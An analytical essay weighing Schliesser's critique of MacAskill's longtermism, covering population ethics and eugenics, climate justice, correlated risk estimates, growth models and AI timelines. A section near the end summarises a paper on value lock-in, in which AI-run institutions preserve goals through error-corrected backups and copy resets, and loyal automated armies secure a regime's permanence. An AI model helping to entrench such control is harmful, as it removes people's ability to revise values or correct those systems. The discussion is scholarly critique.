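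Schliesser thinks this leaves out most of the history. The word "secular" excludes Plato, George Berkeley, Malthus and the economist Nassau Senior, all of whom, he says, shaped the early utilitarians. Even without them, there is plenty of secular material. Sixteenth-century writers on reason of state, the theory of how a government preserves and strengthens itself, made the size and quality of the population part of the art of ruling. In the seventeenth century, William Petty made that art more scientific "while terrorizing the Irish". Later, Francis Galton, Karl Pearson, Ronald Fisher and Francis Edgeworth developed much of modern statistics and social science while thinking about who was having children. Schliesser adds that any society that prizes "good breeding" practises a kind of population ethics.

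Most of these people managed populations or wanted to, which is different from evaluating them. Petty wanted to strengthen the English state, so he asked how many subjects it had and how to make them more useful. A population ethicist asks whether a world with more people in it is a better world. A person can do either without the other. But a government that encourages one group to have children and sterilises another has made a judgment about whose lives are worth adding, even if it has no theory. Schliesser therefore gives the better history of the judgments people have made about populations, while MacAskill is closer to the truth about the theoretical question.

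Even on that question, MacAskill's history is thin. Schliesser's best example is Edgeworth, whom he names but does not discuss. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth took up a problem in population ethics when he tried to find the number and quality of people, and the distribution of goods and labour, that would produce the greatest possible happiness. Knutsson (2024), in a long essay on the state of the field, would start it with Jan Narveson's 1967 article "Utilitarianism and New Generations". By 1971, Timothy Sprigge had argued that adding happy people might be a good thing in itself, and Hermann Vetter had argued that, as far as the welfare of the child and its parents goes, it is morally preferable not to have children. The central disagreement was therefore in print thirteen years before *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit did not start from nothing, though MacAskill could fairly call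 the earlier attention sporadic.

Eugenicists did some of the early work, but that doesn't make the ideas false. *Imperfect Parfit* (The Philosophers' Magazine, 2024) describes a norm among philosophers that ideas must be judged on their merits, however odd the person who had them. The norm also covers ideas with ugly origins, and it is a good one for questions of truth. Schubert and colleagues could use the chi-squared test, which Pearson devised, to compare their groups without accepting any of his opinions about race.

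The total view, however, has some bearing on who should have children, whereas the chi-squared test has none. A planner can raise the total either by adding people or by selecting the people who will have the best lives. If one possible child would live at a level of 80 and another at 60, the total is higher with the first, which gives the planner a reason to take an interest in the parents. The total view provides that reason today, whatever Galton believed. The eugenic programmes showed how badly officials can judge who will live well, so any estimate of the theory's inductive risk should take that history into account.

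### Other people's children

Schliesser's main charge in the January post is that population ethics "generates an unhealthy interest in other people's reproductive choices". A commenter, engels, asked whether environmental ethics generates an unhealthy interest in what people buy, or sexual ethics in their sex lives. Engels argued that each of these fields deals with choices that affect others, and that nosiness is an abuse of the field. Schliesser would have to reply from the historical record, and he does say that most population ethicists of the past worried unduly about the children of the poor, the Irish and the Jews. Another commenter, steven t johnson, pointed out that calls for a smaller population are no safer, since eugenicists wanted fewer of the people they considered the wrong sort.

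MacAskill wants people to have more children, and he mostly discusses their number rather than their quality. He argues that children grow up to pay taxes, build infrastructure and develop new ideas, and that a sufficiently good life is also good for the child who lives it. Schliesser answers that in some political settings people do not see every group's children as future taxpayers. MacAskill writes that governments should not limit access to contraception or ban abortion. Schliesser points out that this rules out only restrictions. A government could still reward births in families it expects to raise productive citizens, and some IVF policies already take account of parental "risk factors" for the child's welfare. Schliesser suspects that MacAskill is "strategically, even wisely, silent" about this.

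MacAskill's silence about selective incentives is poor evidence that he supports them, and a government that wants more births can pay every family the same amount. But he recommends voting and political activism as well as voluntary effort, and a movement that wins elections can use taxes and law. Schliesser can fairly ask which uses of them it would reject. MacAskill could answer most of this objection by rejecting selective incentives as clearly as he rejects bans.

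### Climate injustice and the 80 trillion

The first part of the series is about what longtermists owe to people alive now. Schliesser opens with a passage in which MacAskill considers warming of seven to ten degrees. Such warming would do enormous harm to poor countries in the tropics, which have contributed least to climate change, and MacAskill calls this "a colossal injustice". But he argues that it is hard to see how this would lead directly to the collapse of civilisation, because richer countries could adapt.

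Schliesser says this is the only place where the book confronts injustice. That is too strong for a book with so much about slavery, but climate justice does drop out at this point, even as decarbonisation keeps coming back. MacAskill's chapter is about whether civilisation would survive, and civilisation could survive the ruin of the tropics. Schliesser adds that the injustice has already begun, and that Pakistan and Sri Lanka are arguably cases where bad government has worsened the effects of climate change. He would expect the diagnosis to lead to some discussion of reparations, or at least of prevention and mitigation, and he gives three reasons why it doesn't.

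One factor is the number of future people. Suppose a project reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million. If 80 trillion people are still to come, the project counts as saving 80 million expected lives, ten times as many as a famine programme that is certain to save 8 million. Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate, which Schubert and colleagues quote, is at least 10 quadrillion future lives. On that figure, the same project counts as saving 10 billion expected lives, more than the number of people now alive, so it would outweigh saving all of them. Schliesser credits this point to the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who wrote in a review of MacAskill's earlier work that the expected value of preventing an existential risk "dwarfs" that of curing cancer or preventing genocide.

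He also argues that a theory that considers only future consequences has trouble accounting for past wrongs. Suppose it costs $5,000 to rehouse a family that lost its home to a flood made worse by other countries' emissions, and $4,000 to rehouse an equally poor family whose house simply fell down. If the benefits are the same, a donor who counts only future benefits will help the second family, even if the donor helped to cause the flood. A utilitarian can reply that compensation has good effects of its own, such as discouraging polluters and perhaps persuading poor countries to join a climate agreement. But then the flooded family gets the money only if nothing else would be more useful, whereas someone who believes in reparations thinks the family is owed it.

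The last reason is MacAskill's "we", which often seems to mean all humanity. Schliesser says it clearly leaves out the victims of climate injustice, and that MacAskill makes this explicit when he describes his likely readers. This is the weakest of the three reasons, because an author who asks well-off readers what they can do has to address them, and the people they might help can still count fully in the answer. But the "we" becomes a problem if the same readers also decide which losses civilisation can bear.

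### Sacrifice, overlap and the total view

Schliesser acknowledges that MacAskill denies in many places in the book that we should sacrifice the present generation to an uncertain future. But Schliesser distinguishes sacrificing people's interests from undoing harms they have already suffered. A rule against sacrifice stops a longtermist from making the flooded family worse off, but it doesn't give the family any claim on the longtermist's money.

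In *The Case for Longtermism* (2022), MacAskill argues that the conflict is smaller than it looks, because there is "remarkable overlap" between what is best for people now and what is best for posterity. Air pollution from fossil fuels kills millions of people every year, disproportionately in poor countries, so moving away from these fuels helps both present and future people. He says the same of preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Schliesser asked for both prevention and compensation. MacAskill's argument is a good answer on prevention, but it doesn't address compensation, since clean energy doesn't compensate people already harmed.

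Parfit did not think the second gap cancelled the claims of the living. *Derek Parfit*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 2015 talk in which he praised groups working to reduce suffering and early deaths among the world's poorest people and called this "the greatest moral problem" that rich people are likely to face. He had planned a further volume of *On What Matters* on both global poverty and existential risk but never wrote it, so we don't know how he would have divided money between them.

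In *Sidgwick Defended* (January 2026), Chappell also replies to Quiggin that longtermism need not assume the total view. But the calculation that yields 80 million lives does assume something like it, because it counts a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death. Many people think that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, which Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, calls the intuition of neutrality. On that view, only the 8 billion people now alive count in the extinction project, and its value falls from 80 million lives to 8,000. MacAskill therefore needs to defeat the intuition to conclude that we should try to make future civilisation "big". Wolfendale calls one of MacAskill's arguments against neutrality "truly, characteristically bad", and Setiya objects in Boston Review's *The New Moral Mathematics* that his case rests on contentious claims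 in population ethics.

But longtermists have other aims besides a larger population. Suppose 80 trillion people are going to exist whatever we do, and that locking in bad values would make each of their lives 1 per cent worse. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing this is worth 800,000 whole lives, and none of that value comes from adding people. So Chappell is right that longtermism can do without the total view. But the people Schliesser is worried about are still outweighed, because this results from impartial aggregation, which the average view and many others share.

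Schliesser makes a similar point to Chappell's, that someone might want civilisation to last for the sake of peace, leisure or the arts and sciences without holding any theory of population. He cites the economist Itai Sher's observation that MacAskill sometimes allows for values other than well-being, and concludes that MacAskill's population ethics is either an ad hoc mixture or not essential to longtermism. Parfit's second reason for dreading extinction supports him. A longtermist who appeals to the arts and sciences doesn't rely on the figure of 80 trillion, but still has to say how much music in the year 5000 matters compared with malaria today.

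The rival theories of population also have problems. If adding a person at a welfare level of 50 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding the same person at 90, then the two results must be equally good. But the second is obviously better. Defenders of neutrality have to say that the worlds with and without the extra person are in some way not comparable, which makes it hard to give advice. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no theory of population can meet a short list of plausible conditions all at once.

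Knutsson escapes most of these theorems by rejecting an assumption they share, that more happiness for some people can make up for the misery of others. He ranks outcomes by how much misery they contain, which implies that the best possible population is zero. He readily accepts this, and argues that population ethics looks unsolved partly because the philosophers who take it up tend to be those who find it unsolved. Most people would reject his conclusion about population. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and Chinese about extinction within the next hundred years. Between 66 and 70 per cent in each sample called it bad, fewer than 10 per cent called it good, and the rest, up to about a quarter, said it would be neither.

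The same surveys are awkward for longtermists too. Asked about extinction on its own, 63 per cent of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another sample ranked it against seven other issues and put it sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American in the first sample put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent but thought it would have to reach 30 per cent to be the highest priority. In an experiment by Coleman and colleagues, first asking people about a risk to a city of one million lowered the median threshold from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, but hardly changed their preferences between preventing extinction and spending on present problems. A short course in expected value did not change their priorities either. They may be making a mistake about very large numbers,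 as a longtermist would say, or they may think that the sick and the poor have a claim on them that isn't captured by the numbers.

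## The evidence from probabilities and growth models

Longtermist calculations depend on probabilities that nobody can measure directly, and Schliesser thinks MacAskill handles them badly. His post of 24 November 2022 discusses two reasons MacAskill gives why decarbonisation might stall. Military tension between the major economies could end international coordination, or technology could stagnate for so long that nobody develops what the world needs to stop emitting carbon. MacAskill puts both risks at around one in three. Schliesser finds the worries apt but thinks it odd to treat them as independent. If coordination broke down so badly that a world war followed, the war would release a great deal of carbon and there would be no coordination left to limit it.

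His example connects war with emissions, not with stagnation, so it doesn't show that war and stagnation are correlated. They may well be connected in other ways, but if they are independent, the chance of both is 1/3 × 1/3, and the chance of at least one is 1 minus the chance of escaping both, or 1 − 2/3 × 2/3.

| Relation between the two risks | Both happen | At least one happens |
|---|---|---|
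| Independent | 1/9 (11%) | 5/9 (56%) |
| Always happen together | 1/3 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| Never happen together | 0 | 2/3 (67%) |

In every row, the chance of each risk taken alone is still one in three. Correlation can therefore make a double failure up to three times as likely without making either failure more likely. It also makes it more likely that neither happens. Either failure could stall decarbonisation, and Schliesser's correction would lower the chance of at least one occurring. On MacAskill's figures, that chance is 56 per cent if the risks are independent, but only 33 per cent if they always occur together.

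A tendency for disasters to coincide would be bad for the survival of civilisation if two disasters at once do far more damage than the same two at different times. Suppose each of two disasters has a one-in-three chance of happening, and either alone does 10 units of damage but both together do 100. The expected damage is about 16 units if they are independent and 33 if they always coincide. If both together do only 20, it is 6.7 either way.

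The tensions that end coordination could also make stagnation less likely, since MacAskill thinks that military rivalry speeds up technology. He isn't committed to treating the two as independent, because in the passage Schliesser quotes he doesn't multiply the two figures and concludes only that there is a "substantial chance" of getting stuck.

### War and the other risks

Schliesser makes the stronger claim that some of the individual figures are too low. MacAskill reports a 23 per cent chance of a third world war by 2050 and a 1 per cent risk from engineered pandemics. Schliesser says the numbers for pandemics and stagnation seem "rather optimistic" because the risks are in fact correlated or systemic.

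Correlation alone can't show this. Schliesser also has to assume that the 1 per cent leaves out the effect of war. If it does, and if a world war would triple the risk (a multiplier chosen for illustration), the pandemic risk is 0.77 × 1 per cent plus 0.23 × 3 per cent, or 1.46 per cent. MacAskill adds that if the annual risk of war stayed the same after 2050, another world war this century would be more likely than not. The chance would be about 52 per cent, which would raise the pandemic risk to roughly 2 per cent.

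But if the people who estimated the risk at 1 per cent had already allowed for war, the estimate stays at 1 per cent. The same tripling would then put the risk at about 0.7 per cent without a war and 2.1 per cent with one. People who estimate the chance of an event normally try to consider every way it could happen, so Schliesser would need to show that these people forgot about war. He would have trouble finding out, which is partly MacAskill's fault. Schliesser complains that MacAskill's endnotes often send readers to a website and that the calculations are buried in the papers the website cites.

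MacAskill recognises the connection. On the same page as the 23 per cent, he writes that great power war "increases the risk of a host of other risks to civilization". In an endnote, he adds that most of the risk we face comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. Other longtermists reason the same way. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, suggests in *Great power war* that preventing conflict might also lower the chance of future pandemics. But MacAskill could have given separate pandemic figures for a world with a great power war and a world without one.

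A commenter signing as oldster ridiculed the 23 per cent as spurious precision, but pooling many people's guesses produces unrounded numbers like this. On Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, where about 3,300 people have made forecasts, the chance stood at 22 per cent in September 2026. With fewer years left before 2050, that implies a slightly higher annual risk than 23 per cent did in 2022. The second digit hardly matters, since raising the chance of war to 30 per cent only moves the pandemic risk from 1.46 to 1.6 per cent, whereas assuming that war multiplies the pandemic risk by ten moves it to about 3 per cent.

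Schliesser also complains that MacAskill has no theory of what produces these numbers. The chances of war and of successful decarbonisation both depend on how states deal with one another, yet MacAskill refers to "the international system" and "international norms" without explaining how they work. Schliesser allows that MacAskill could treat great power politics as the work of a few leaders, independent of institutions, but MacAskill doesn't develop that view for the future. A movement that wants to lower the 23 per cent needs some idea of which treaties or institutions would do it, even if forecasters can be well calibrated without a theory.

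### Climate risk and Becker's footnote

The research for MacAskill's book did include a model of one link between risks. *Climate Change & Longtermism*, a book-length study from 2022, traces a path from failed harvests to civil war, and then to war between states. Its author's best guess is that climate change creates an indirect risk of existential catastrophe of about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get the estimate above 1 in 1,000. He admits that many of the inputs have essentially no literature behind them and that such models can give false precision. The model also covers climate change leading to war, whereas Schliesser worried about war preventing action on climate change.

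In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues that MacAskill and Toby Ord disagree with mainstream scientific opinion on what extreme warming would do to civilisation, partly because they fail to imagine how warming could interact with other risks. He cites Schliesser's review in a note, and one reader objected that a philosopher's book review is not a summary of mainstream views on global warming.

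The objection is right about the scientific claim, since Schliesser's post doesn't survey climate scientists' opinions. But the post is a good source for the complaint about interacting risks, which Schliesser makes himself. There may also not be much mainstream opinion on extreme warming to disagree with. MacAskill writes that most research deals with warming of less than five degrees. *Climate Change & Longtermism* considers a case in which changes in cloud cover add eight degrees to five degrees of earlier warming, and says that nobody has studied the impacts.

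### Is society unusually malleable?

On 5 December 2022, Schliesser discussed the idea behind MacAskill's image of history as molten glass, that societies go through "early plasticity, later rigidity". MacAskill's example is China. During the Hundred Schools of Thought, before the first empire, rival philosophies competed and the culture could have taken many shapes. By the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, it was much harder to change. MacAskill thinks the whole world is now in a period like that of the Hundred Schools.

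Schliesser objects that MacAskill offers no measure of plasticity and little evidence that it is unusually high today. MacAskill also undermines the claim when he writes elsewhere of "homogeneity" and a "single global culture". A commenter, TM, pointed out that David Graeber and David Wengrow say almost the opposite in *The Dawn of Everything*, describing our age as politically "stuck" compared with prehistory, also without a meaningful measure. Researchers could track how fast answers to the same survey questions change, but surveys go back only a few decades, so this method can't measure plasticity in ancient China.

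MacAskill could give up the comparison, though. His argument requires only that values can still change and that something may soon stop them from changing.

Schliesser draws a different lesson from China. Historians also call the time of the Hundred Schools the Warring States period, and he sees the same mixture of intellectual fertility and constant war in Machiavelli's Italy. He concludes that "the absence of empire is beneficial to value pluralism", although he doesn't think pluralism requires war. Max Weber attributed pluralism to the division of labour, and Plato and al-Farabi attributed it to the many human passions that flourish in democracies. Schliesser therefore thinks anyone who fears rigidity should study the institutions that prevent empire and protect diversity. He says MacAskill mentions institutional design once and doesn't use it.

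That is too harsh, because the book does make proposals, several of which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his review. For example, MacAskill suggests international norms or laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, thinks these proposals are dangerous, because a body powerful enough to limit competition between nations could also lock in everyone's values. MacAskill recognises a version of this problem, which he calls the lock-in paradox, in which we may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

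### Does lock-in need world peace?

MacAskill calls artificial intelligence the key technology for lock-in. He says writing let ideas influence society for thousands of years, and AI could extend that to millions. Schliesser replies that writing produced an explosion of ideas rather than limiting their number, and that rival armies can use the same technology for opposite ends. MacAskill can accept both points, because he is worried about how long values last. AI could preserve any set of values, and the world's values would become uniform only if people with one set gained control over everyone else.

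He cites *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) on how this could happen. Their argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. An institution run by such systems could store its goals digitally, with error correction to keep the copies accurate and backups in many places. When a difficult decision came up, it could start a fresh copy of the original system, in case the ones in daily use had drifted. It would not have to replace an ageing ruler or rely on human soldiers, who might rebel.

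Schliesser picks out the paper's claim that an institution like this could keep pursuing its goals for millions of years or more if most of the leading economic and military powers agreed to create it and made it strong enough to defend itself. He infers that lock-in would need something close to world peace, and finds it utopian to expect this from great powers under the stress of climate change.

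But the sentence gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. Finnveden and colleagues write that they assume a single dominant power only to show that stability is feasible "at least" in those circumstances. They think it plausible that lasting stability would not require one, and that the world's values might settle by default once people stopped dying of old age, could easily give AI any goal, and had no major technologies left to invent. A dominant power could also arise without agreement. In a passage Hanson quotes, MacAskill writes that conquest is the most dramatic path to a single global value system and "may well be the most likely". Schliesser notes in the same post that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting lock-in came from conquest, and he calls lock-in the project of "team evil". So war could also bring about what he says requires peace.

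MacAskill's later account moves further from general agreement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders rely on a much smaller coalition. Human supporters may waver, but a regime could much more easily secure permanent loyalty from AI.

Schliesser's argument about likelihood is stronger. Finnveden and colleagues say they are mostly arguing about feasibility, and they think getting other actors to agree is a much larger obstacle than cost. They also can't rule out every way in which an AI's values might drift. Hanson thinks drift is a serious problem. He points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely but often change their values, and that software "consistently rots" even though nobody has to let it die. Resetting a system to its original state is a partial answer, but a system that never learned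 anything would cope badly with a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues' paper supports MacAskill's claim that permanent lock-in is possible, but it gives no figure for how probable it is.

### Jones's model and the arrival of AI

MacAskill's argument about stagnation relies partly on the Stanford economist Chad Jones. Schliesser calls Jones's model a dressed-up version of the Solow-Swan model, the standard account in which output depends on capital, labour and a level of technology that the model doesn't explain. Jones adds an explanation, which is that people discover ideas. A larger population therefore has more researchers, makes more discoveries and becomes richer. If the population shrinks, discoveries slow down, and they slow faster if each new idea is harder to find than the last.

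A simplified version shows why growth can stop. Suppose living standards initially grow at 1 per cent a year while the number of researchers falls by 1 per cent a year. If ideas never got harder to find, living standards would approach a ceiling of about 2.7 times their present level. If instead a given number of researchers produced only an eighth as much percentage growth each time living standards doubled, the ceiling would be (1 + bg/d)^(1/b) times the present level. Here g is the initial growth rate, d is the rate at which the number of researchers falls, and b, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 3. The ceiling is therefore the cube root of 4, or about 1.6, times the present level.

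In a passage that Schliesser quotes, Jones writes that such results "are not a forecast" and lists ways in which the model could fail. AI could help produce ideas, medicine could reduce mortality to zero, or evolution could favour groups with high fertility. Schliesser adds that small errors grow over the long term. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the growth rate changes projected income by about 10 per cent after a century, but by a factor of 2.7 after a thousand years. Schliesser says that any collective decision based on this model and the prospect of world peace would express "a lovely faith".

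Schliesser overstates MacAskill's confidence when he says the argument rests on stagnation being inevitable. MacAskill puts the chance of prolonged stagnation at one in three. He does think growth must stop eventually because the universe contains a limited number of atoms, but that is a separate claim about a far more distant limit.

Schliesser's best point about the model concerns education. MacAskill says that if all the world's new technology came from Switzerland, progress would be glacial, and that a shrinking world population would put everyone in that position. Schliesser asks about educating much of the world to Swiss standards instead. He suspects that MacAskill and Jones pass over this because in the model the benefit happens only once. But a one-time benefit can still be large. If better education immediately gave the world five times as many researchers, the ceiling in the example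 would rise from 1.6 to 2.5 times present living standards. Everyone could share the gain, because one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. A longtermist worried about stagnation therefore has a strong reason to care about development in poor countries, which Schliesser says the book doesn't present as an especially important end.

He also suggests that the model, more than the values of Silicon Valley donors, explains MacAskill's interest in AI. If AI systems can do research, the number of researchers can grow while the population shrinks. In the example above, living standards would keep growing at 1 per cent a year if total research effort, human and artificial, rose by 3 per cent a year.

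In 2022, MacAskill put the chance of AGI within fifty years at "no lower than 10%". In late 2026, forecast timelines are much shorter, and AGI could plausibly arrive in the 2030s or sooner. MacAskill has told 80,000 Hours that he now works on "AGI preparedness" and takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within a few years.

This weakens the argument that falling birth rates will bring stagnation. A one-in-three chance of stagnation now requires at least a one-in-three chance that such AI doesn't arrive or doesn't keep progress going. Alex SL, a commenter on Schliesser's December post, gave a reason it might not keep progress going. A machine that produced thousands of theories in an instant would still have to compete for money and laboratories to test them. That is a good reason not to expect AI to transform science overnight, but steady growth requires much less.
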